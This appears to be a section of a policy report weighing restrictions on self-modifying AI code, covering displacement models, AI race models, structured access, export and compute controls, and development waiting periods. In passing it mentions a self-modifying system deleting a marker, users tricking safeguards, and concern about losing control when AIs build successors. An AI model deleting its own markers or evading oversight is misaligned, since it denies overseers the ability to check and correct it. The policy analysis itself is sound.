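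Invited inspectors also have to keep up with a system that modifies itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a single time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. METR's study lasted eleven weeks and used records that Anthropic supplied. The Darwin Gödel Machine's whole run took two weeks, so inspectors of a similar private system would need continuing access to its version history to catch a deleted marker before later versions built on it. Separately from METR's study, Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators. Other experts will be able to check their findings only if the evaluators can share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

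## How can the risk avoided be weighed against the risk displaced?

Restricting self-modifying code prevents some risky work, but part of that work may move elsewhere, and outsiders find fewer faults in the code. A small model can compare these effects on one scale. It uses invented numbers, but it shows which real numbers would settle the question.

### A model of displacement

Suppose a restriction prevents $q$ units of development by people denied the code, where a unit is a project of some standard size. Each unit would have carried risk $h$. A share $d$ of the work, the displacement rate, reappears elsewhere at $k$ times the risk, and the loss of outside scrutiny adds a cost $c$. The change in total risk is

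$$\Delta R = -qh + dqkh + c$$

A negative result means that the restriction made the world safer. With $q = 10$, $h = 1$ and $k = 3$, the model gives these illustrative results:

| Displacement rate | Risk prevented | Risk displaced | Cost of lost scrutiny | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 12 | 0 | +2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | +1 |

In the second row, the restriction eliminates six of ten projects but still increases the risk, because the four that reappear are each three times as dangerous. In the third row, displacement is low, but the loss of scrutiny cancels the benefit.

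Rearranging the formula shows that a restriction helps only if

$$dk < 1 - \frac{c}{qh}$$

When $c$ is zero, the displacement rate must be below $1/k$, or one third in this example, for the restriction to reduce risk. If the new developers are as careful as the old ones, any rate below 100 percent reduces risk. If they are twice as careful, the restriction halves the risk even when all the work moves. Raising $c$ to 5 lowers the limit in the example from one third to one sixth.

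People can therefore disagree about how dangerous the code is and still agree on whether a restriction helps, as long as lost scrutiny is negligible, because $q$ and $h$ then affect only how much it helps or hurts. When scrutiny is valuable, $q$ and $h$ can also affect whether the restriction helps, since a fixed loss of scrutiny is easier to justify if the code is very dangerous.

It's easy to overestimate $k$ by comparing the wrong developers. Suppose a careful company withholds its code from a careless startup, and an equally careless startup does the work instead. Then $k$ is 1, although both startups are less careful than the company. The company would be the right comparison only if the restriction stopped its own work. $k$ is an average over all the displaced work. If half of it goes to developers as careful as the original ones and half to developers five times as dangerous, $k$ is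 3.

The model adds risks together, which works when they are small. Ten projects that each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe have a combined chance of 65 percent, but adding their risks gives 100 percent. The model also leaves out any good the prevented projects would have done.

### The parallel with carbon leakage

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one country makes pollution more expensive, some factories may move or lose business to competitors abroad. The carbon leakage rate is the resulting increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the reduction at home. It corresponds to the displacement rate, and "leakage" here does not refer to leaked code.

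*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews studies of schemes in which governments cap emissions and companies trade permits. Across 25 modeling studies, estimated leakage ranged from −8.25 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. It was almost 5 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. In one study cited in the review, leakage through trade competition would fall from 28 to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's efforts.

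Estimates based on what happened after countries tightened their policies tend to be lower. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, used data on manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and found a median leakage rate of about 3 percent and an average of 14 percent. Another OECD study, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, roughly estimated that leakage through trade offset 13 percent of the emission cuts at cement and steel plants. Both papers leave out other routes, such as a fall in fuel prices that leads other countries to burn more, so they don't prove that the models overestimated leakage.

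Some of these other routes could have equivalents in AI. If a restriction left computing power idle, chips might become cheaper for everyone else. Leakage can also be negative, because cleaner technology developed under a climate policy can spread to countries without one. Safety methods developed under an AI restriction might spread the same way.

Carbon leakage differs from code displacement mainly in $k$. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so $k$ is 1, and a climate policy with 27 percent leakage keeps 73 percent of its effect. With $k = 3$, a restriction on code with the same displacement rate would keep only 19 percent, before counting any loss of scrutiny. The carbon figures are also poor guides to $d$, because a steelworks is expensive to move, whereas a programmer rebuilt a rough equivalent of AlphaEvolve in less than a week.

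### How long the code stays exclusive

The displacement model treats prevented work as gone for good, but people denied the code often get it or an equivalent later. Suppose leaks happen at a constant rate of $a$ per month and reinvention at a constant rate of $b$, independently of each other. The chance that neither has happened after $t$ months is $e^{-at}\times e^{-bt}$. Adding up this chance over all future months gives the expected exclusivity period:

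$$\int_0^\infty e^{-(a+b)t}\,dt = \frac{1}{a+b}$$

If a leak would take 24 months on average and reinvention 6, then $a = 1/24$, $b = 1/6$ and the expected period is 4.8 months. Perfect security sets $a$ to zero but raises the expected period only to 6 months. Hiding the method well enough to double the time to reinvention would raise it to 8 months without any change in security.

Six months for reinvention is within the range of measured lags for open-weight models, but 24 months for a leak is a guess. If leaks took two months on average, as they might for a scaffold that every customer receives, the developer could expect 1.5 months of exclusivity, and perfect security would quadruple that to six months.

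With an average of 4.8 months, Bostrom's developer has a 29 percent chance ($e^{-6(a+b)}$) of getting the six months it needs to make its system controllable. Perfect security would raise that chance to only 37 percent.

Constant rates simplify the calculation but are unrealistic. A rival that has worked on a problem for five months is usually closer to solving it than one that has just started, so $b$ should rise over time. Leaks and reinvention are also connected, since a partial leak can show a rival which approach to try.

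### What the delay is used for

Suppose a careless developer gets equivalent code 4.8 months late and then does exactly what it would have done at the start. If the danger is a single catastrophe, the restriction has only postponed it. The delay reduces the risk only if something improves in the meantime, for example, if safety researchers find better ways to control the system or defenders repair the software it could attack.

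Let $g$ be the monthly rate at which this work shrinks the remaining risk while the code is exclusive. With the same leak and reinvention rates, the average share of the risk left at the end is

$$\frac{a+b}{a+b+g}$$

If safety work removes risk at a rate of 10 percent a month ($g = 0.1$), about 68 percent of the risk remains. Perfect security lowers that to about 63 percent, while doubling the pace of the safety work lowers it to 51 percent. If nobody does safety work, all of the risk remains, however good the security is.

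Steady harms such as fraud are a partial exception. A delay spares people a few months of fraud even if nobody uses the time for anything else, but it does little about the years of fraud that may follow.

There is hardly any evidence about $g$. Companies don't publish figures on how much of their lead they spend on safety.

Competition can also make a delay less useful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy risky AI. A first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but they may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. If they are all waiting for someone else to run the tests, a longer delay produces little new knowledge.

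### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

A restriction also changes what rivals know about each other, which can affect how much care they take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied this in *Racing to the Precipice* with a model in which $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

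A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 1$, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, ability decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its level by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing to a rival. But in the $1/n$ of cases in which it would have won anyway, it increases the chance of disaster by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

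$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team and $e$ is enmity. At that level, the second team has nothing to gain by taking more risk to overtake the leader. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows full safety.

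The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability matters a lot, high enmity ($\mu = 2$, $e = 1$) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Ability matters little, lower enmity ($\mu = 0.5$, $e = 0.5$) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in both cases when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. Teams that know only their own capability take the largest risks when they are weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are known, even a very strong leader takes risks if another team is close behind. This makes full information the most dangerous condition in the first row, but not in the second.

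More competitors usually increase the risk. In the first row, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 percent with no information and from 42 to 67 percent with full information. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Displacement that adds competitors could therefore increase risk even if each new competitor is as careful as the existing firms.

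The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports secrecy about progress more than secrecy about code. Rivals can test a released AI system on public benchmarks without seeing its code, so withholding the code does not hide their capabilities from each other. A report such as METR's on the pace of Anthropic's research might intensify a race in the way the model describes, but it could also alert governments, which the model does not include.

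The teams in the model also can't share code, because their capabilities are fixed. Publication would probably narrow the gap between teams, which makes the leader less careful. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing technology could build trust and reduce enmity, which makes everyone more careful. The model can't show which effect is larger.

### What changes when the assumptions change

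One of the model's strongest assumptions is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two countries have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

where the $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. At $m = 0$ the race is a coin toss. At $m = 6$, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

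When luck plays a large enough part in who wins the race, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because a country gains less by cutting safety and countries that discover a large gap compete less. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous only when $m$, which measures how reliably a small lead wins, exceeds 6. Nobody has measured that reliability for AI.

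Their historical cases show both effects. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly revealed a close race, and the United States gave its own delayed satellite project higher priority. Secrecy made the missile race worse. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since other cases might fit it less well.

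Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. Both sides then take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with everyone. Self-modifying code is closer to this version, since anyone with a copy can cause an accident without winning anything.

Knowing whether a rival has stopped affects a race differently from knowing how capable the rival is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ruins both depends on how far the leader has gone. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other will, but a firm that stopped alone would lose ground and still face the danger created by its rival. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news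 travels too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

Faster news does not always help, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. The model also assumes that there are only two firms and that a firm that stops can never resume. Still, the model gives developers a reason to let inspectors confirm a pause, even if the code stays private.

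These results depend on how people behave in a race, and there is little direct evidence about that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player game. A safe choice advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. Players took more risks after an opponent had done so, and tended to take more when they were behind.

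The researchers had not planned these last two analyses in advance. The effect of the opponent's choice was consistent, but the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers also did not compare players who could see a rival's progress with players who could not, so the experiment does not test the central claim about information.

### When racing developers publish their code

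A restriction by one company delays others less if a rival publishes something equivalent. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model when a developer in a race would choose to do so. Developer $i$ starts at position $d_i$, which here measures its scientific progress, not a displacement rate. Its choice $a_i$ is 1 if it publishes and 0 if it does not. Publishing gains it $\delta_i$ from outside contributors and reputation, but also gives each rival $j$ a gain of $\Delta_{ij}$. Its final position is

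$$\mu_i = d_i + \delta_i a_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\Delta_{ji}a_j$$

Each developer tries to maximize its lead over its strongest rival, or minimize its deficit. It therefore publishes its code if the community's help would advance it more than the code would advance whichever rival ends up strongest.

Suppose the leader is at 100 and a follower is at 60, and either would gain 5 from community contributions by publishing its code. The follower's code would add only 2 to the leader, so the follower publishes and reduces its deficit from 40 to 37. The leader's code would add 20 to the follower, so the leader doesn't publish, because doing so would cut its advantage from 40 to 25.

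This result fits both the Chinese companies that published their weights while catching up and Alibaba's decision to withhold its latest flagship model. But the result comes from a theoretical model in which developers earn no revenue, so it can't distinguish this motive from a wish to sell access.

Adding a third developer can reverse the leader's choice. If the third developer is at 90 and would gain only 3 from the leader's code, publishing increases the leader's advantage over its nearest rival from 10 to 12, even though the follower at 60 still gains 20. Predictions therefore depend on accurate estimates of what each developer would gain. Mladenovic and colleagues assume that developers know these gains and that the gain from one developer's code doesn't depend on what others publish. In practice, a developer that already has one scaffold usually gains less from a second, similar one.

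They also examine when developers' choices maximize social welfare, which they define as total scientific progress, with no term for accidents or misuse. By this measure, publishing a program that breaks into computers is beneficial as long as it adds enough to progress. The model helps explain why a follower might end a leader's exclusivity, but it doesn't show whether doing so would make the world safer.

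In other models, a follower's access is something to bargain over. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile or less capable follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so giving it the code could remove an obstacle to that use. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some discoveries in return for the follower's promise not to pursue one kind of technology. For example, a developer might offer ordinary coding tools to a rival that agrees not to build self-modifying ones, but someone would have to check that the rival kept its promise.

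### Which numbers are measurements and which are guesses

| Quantity | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Reinvention rate, $b$ | Measured lags for open-weight models; a few dated cases for search programs |
| Leak rate, $a$ | Known leaks, but no count of undetected thefts or of secrets that held |
| Displacement rate, $d$ | None for AI development; some figures on where people get models |
| Relative risk, $k$ | Safety tests and policy grades for some developers, but no comparable accident rates |
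| Prevented work, $q$, and its risk, $h$ | Guesses |
| Cost of lost scrutiny, $c$ | Examples of faults that outsiders found, but no total |
| Value of delay, $g$ | A guess |
| Enmity, decisiveness and gains from publishing | Assumptions in the race models |

Even the reinvention rate is only partly measured, because the lag for open-weight models includes help from distillation and published research. Catastrophic risk has no record of past cases to count, so *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a 15 percent chance that racing to superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Changing such an assumption can change whether a country in a model prefers to race or pause.

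Better evidence on displacement would be especially valuable. If displacement rates of 0.2 and 0.4 seem equally likely in the first example, the restriction changes risk by −4 or +2, for an average of −1, so it seems worth imposing even though it has an even chance of doing harm. If a study could reveal the true rate first, the government would impose the restriction only when the rate was 0.2, and the average change would be −2. The study would therefore reduce average risk by a further 1, as much as the restriction does without it.

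## Which restrictions delay dangerous use with the least displacement?

Without measured displacement rates, a comparison has to rely on how each restriction works and what people could do instead. Letting people use a system without giving them a copy probably delays misuse with the least displacement, because most customers still get what they want and have little reason to go elsewhere. Limits on computing power slow the training of large models but hardly affect scaffolds. Only a limit on use can slow a developer that already has both the code and the chips.

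| Restriction | Who it slows | Ways round it | Who can still inspect the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | People who want a copy or a forbidden use | Tricking the safeguards, distillation, open models | People the developer lets in |
| Scheduled release | Everyone outside, until the release date | A rival's open model | Anyone, after the release date |
| Export license | Foreigners without a license, friendly or not | Theft, foreign equivalents | Mostly people in the home country |
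| Limits on computing power | Companies that train large models | Smuggling, home-made chips, smaller projects | Anyone who could before |
| Waiting period | The developer with the newest model | Work the rule exempts, firms it doesn't cover | Anyone who could before, with more time |
| Agreement between states | Developers in every country that signs | Secret projects, countries that stay out | Anyone who could before, plus any agreed inspectors |

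### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name. It distinguishes software as information, which people can read and copy, from software as a tool, which they can use. Publishing code gives away both, but a developer that runs the code on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

Shevlane divides the necessary safeguards into use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from altering the system or building a version without the use controls. A developer needs both, because anyone who can retrain a downloaded model can remove its use controls.

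Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a system is a poor way to restrict it, because no partial release can allow only good uses. His example is Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Its developers worried about offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users got no text at all unless they found replacement code online, which gave them the full chatbot. Withholding the search loop from a self-modifying scaffold would probably have the same result, since the loop is short and other people have published similar ones.

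Structured access suits a program that searches for better code because customers have to submit an evaluator, as AlphaEvolve's users do, which shows what they want. The developer could read the evaluator before the search starts and refuse one that rewards breaking into computers. A customer might disguise the goal, but the developer would also see the programs the search produced and could stop the run.

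Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-known example from 2026. Scientific American reports that the company declined to release the original Mythos publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) reports that in June the company offered Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted customers and sold everyone else Fable 5, which was built on the same model but had more restrictions. Anthropic could loosen or tighten either set of restrictions without recalling either model.

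According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." This is Anthropic's own estimate, and the post questions the company's motives. But if it is roughly right, the four-month delay gave competitors time to catch up as well as defenders time to prepare.

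Structured access also turns away people with good reasons to use the system, such as the Hugging Face team whose requests American models blocked. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that both tiered access and export controls push users toward Chinese open models. Tiered access probably drives away fewer users than a complete shutdown, because people outside the trusted group can still buy the restricted version.

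Outsiders lose some, but not necessarily all, of their ability to inspect a hosted system. Shevlane suggests letting academic researchers run tests on a private model's internal workings without receiving the weights. He also suggests that developers could hand decisions about access to another body, or that governments could regulate those decisions. Either change would address the complaint that structured access concentrates power in a few companies.

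### Release on a schedule

American AI companies want Congress to exempt them from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. An October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute would require any company that used this exemption to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each one had passed an independent risk evaluation.

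The effect of delaying the release of a model's weights depends on how the delay compares with the time rivals need to catch up. Suppose the best Chinese open model is six months behind the best closed American one. If the American company releases its weights after three months, the public, including criminals, gets the capability three months sooner than it otherwise would. If the company waits nine months, the release gives the public no new capability, but the released model is three months behind the Chinese one and will attract fewer users. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that the range between too weak and too dangerous is narrow.

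A late release still has some value, because researchers could study the model's internal workings and customers would have a copy that no government could switch off. The evaluation is a harder problem, because developers cannot fully rely on the schedule if evaluators can block a release. The Manhattan Institute already objects to American releases for being unreliable. But without the power to block, the schedule could require the release of a dangerous model.

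Outsiders can rebuild a scaffold whose method is public, as they did with AlphaEvolve, so releasing its code after six or nine months would mostly give them what they had already rebuilt.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

American export law was written for things that cross a border, and the Commerce Department first applied it to AI models that way. In January 2025 it announced a license requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. Officials would deny applications by default, except for 18 friendly destinations such as Britain and Japan (Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025)). The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

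The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 went further, because it treated access to a model on Anthropic's own servers as an export. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models never leave the United States. Foreign customers can use the capability but don't possess the technology. The order also relied on the idea of a "deemed export," which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as sending it abroad.

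According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), the government cited one power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and another to require licenses when items might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason for concern, but finds no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners.

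Three of the department's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support the opposite view, that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the order.

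In Shevlane's terms, the dispute is about whether export law covers the tool or only the information. A hosted model gives its user very little information about how to build another one, but an article in Just Security argues that leading models can probably generate technical information that export law already controls. A narrower rule could cover only those answers and leave ordinary use alone, though the developer would have to identify them among millions of others.

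Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, is more concerned with how the government acted, setting a precedent by private letter without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. A series of such letters could come to work like a rule that nobody had debated. This could also affect displacement, because a foreign company can't plan around the chance that a letter will cut off its supplier overnight the way it can plan around a published threshold.

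Export licenses are better suited to scaffolds and weights that a developer sends abroad as files, but they do little once someone has published the files. Khawam argues that even then, export controls can reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, where a few suppliers control something that many users need.

Someone who downloads a large model still needs chips to run it, and many people use open models through a company that hosts them. The host can cut off a customer who is planning an attack, but the model's developer cannot. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) recommends that policymakers abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and recognize that firms providing access are often in the best position to act. Requiring a license to download a model would be much more disruptive. An article in Just Security warns that developers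 would have to check every user's identity, which would destroy open access.

### The free-speech problem

A rule against publishing code within the United States faces a further obstacle, because publishing code can be a form of speech. In Bernstein's case, the majority held that a license requirement was a prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion. Two later appeals court decisions remain in force. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

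One answer is to restrict code based on what it does. A ban on distributing programs that carry out attacks is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than a ban on discussing how they work. The government would still have to show that the ban serves an important purpose and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. That could be difficult for a general ban on self-modifying scaffolds, since most published ones improve ordinary programming.

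Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, although he considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. American courts already have a model for such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Officials must act within a short fixed time, and they must go to court to justify a refusal instead of leaving the applicant to sue. The court must also decide promptly. Clear criteria and these three safeguards would meet most of the judges' objections in Bernstein's case, but they would also make it harder for officials to block a release on a vague suspicion.

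A scaffold probably has a stronger claim to protection as speech than weights do, because programmers can read it and learn from it, while people don't read weights to learn what someone thinks. A scaffold that has rewritten itself many times falls between the two, since its code is readable but a model wrote much of it. Rules about how a company runs its own system raise fewer speech questions, because they leave the company free to publish.

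### Limits on computing power

In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule on renting advanced chips abroad. American rules already kept Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but many companies believed they could legally rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there served Chinese customers.

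The new rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center worldwide that will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of computing power based on a chip's speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Data centers that share a workload count as one. A data center that later starts serving such a customer also needs a license, even if its chips arrived legally years before, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

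A rough calculation shows what the limit prevents. If training a model takes $C$ operations, and $n$ chips with a top speed of $s$ operations per second run at a fraction $u$ of that speed, the training time is

$$T = \frac{C}{n\,s\,u}$$

An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 750 of them would take more than seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5 and about seven years to train one like GPT-5, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute $C$. The Mendel Gödel Machine ran for about 40 hours on eight H100s, roughly 1 percent of the 750-chip limit. The rule would therefore stop a company from renting enough chips to train a leading model, but not from improving a scaffold.

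The rule raises a dispute similar to the one over hosted models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary. Congress has not passed the act, so a court might find that parts of the rule exceed the department's powers.

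Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, estimates how such controls could affect the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms. In one scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. In the other, the government enforces its limits on rental, stops chip smuggling and withdraws licenses to sell H200 chips to China. Strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times.

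| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The main objection to export controls on chips is that they push China to make its own sooner. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, and others in the industry argue that it would be better to keep China dependent on American computing. Nvidia earns money from sales to China, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. If they are right, the displacement would last, because a chip industry that China builds in response to a restriction will still exist after the restriction ends.

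Rhodium's figures allow a rough check of the objection. If strict enforcement leads to fast growth in Chinese chip production and a deal leads to slow growth, as the objection holds, the gap in 2030 is 5 times either way. On this measure, enforcement would produce a wider gap for a few years and lose nothing by 2030. The comparison leaves out any influence the United States might gain from China's dependence, and what happens after 2030, when a stronger Chinese industry could keep growing and export chips to others. Rhodium doubts that a deal would change Beijing's plans much, and expects China to continue toward self-reliance even if American policy falls between the two scenarios.

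Limits on computing power have an advantage over secrecy because anyone who could already read a system's code can still read it. But they reduce a careful Chinese laboratory's computing power as much as a careless one's.

### Waiting periods

Restrictions on sharing don't limit how fast a developer can use its own system. A company could keep its code secret while its newest model designed the next one with less and less human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people may be more likely to lose control of AI systems if those systems become able to build their successors entirely by themselves.

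On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. He also asked for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Work on safety is exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the legal wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped build another.

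The wait matters more as development speeds up. Suppose the first model in a series takes $T_0$ days to build, each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, and a wait of $W$ days follows each. The time for $n$ models and their waits is

$$T_0\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} + nW$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the first model takes $T_0 = 120$ days to build and each later model takes half as long as the one before ($r = 1/2$). Without a wait, the first ten models take about 240 days, and all later models together take less than one more day. The first ten take 380 days with a 14-day wait per model, 840 with a 60-day wait, and 1,140 with a 90-day wait. However fast building becomes, a wait of $W$ days limits the developer to at most one model every $W$ days. At today's slower pace, a 14-day wait would make less difference because it would be added to a project of several months.

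The formula overstates the delay, because the company's staff and older models can keep working during the wait. The formula also applies to newly trained models, not to scaffolds. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds of self-editing in two weeks without changing its model, so Anthropic's rule, as reported, wouldn't have affected it. A 60-day wait after every round would have stretched that run to 13 years, so a rule for scaffolds would have to apply only to major changes.

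Outsiders also have trouble verifying a delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself where safety work ends and capability work begins, and that nobody outside can see which work its models are doing. Amodei's essay describes another delay with the same problem. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, but only the company knows the original date. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check both delays if they had enough access. But according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, AI companies are not yet giving evaluators the employee-like access they promised.

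A waiting period can displace development too. If only one company waits, its competitors gain time, and customers and staff may move to them. Critics of Amodei's plan noted that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and the day of the essay. Dace's *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down* relates an earlier warning from Anthropic that if one developer paused, with no way to verify it, the least cautious developer could take the lead. A law covering every American developer would remove most of that problem within the country. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that the largest companies would write such a law to suit themselves, and that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against a bad regulator.

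The law would not apply to foreign developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is nine months and each new American model has to wait 75 days, the lead would be gone by the fourth model, assuming Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down, though, because some of their progress appears to come from distilling American models, and they would get new ones to copy less often.

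Amodei wants to slow China by other means, and he supports three bills on chip exports and chip security. Rhodium describes a similar argument for strict controls: if self-improving AI is dangerous enough that its development should be slowed, the United States can accept that delay only if China also slows down. A waiting period at home and limits on chip exports would then complement each other, although the export limits might provoke Chinese investment that makes the waiting period harder to maintain.

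### Agreements between states

An agreement between the United States and China could slow both countries without requiring either to weaken the other. Wider coverage would also leave fewer places for the work to move, as with carbon leakage. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. thezvi replies that this is an objection to America pausing alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

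Each side would need to know that the other was keeping its promise. Large training projects are the easiest to check because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors could count the chips and monitor how companies use them. A shared waiting period would be harder to verify because inspectors would have to see inside a company's research, where the same chips and models can be used for permitted safety work and forbidden work on the same day. A self-modifying scaffold running on eight rented chips would be hard to detect because its operator would look like any other small customer.
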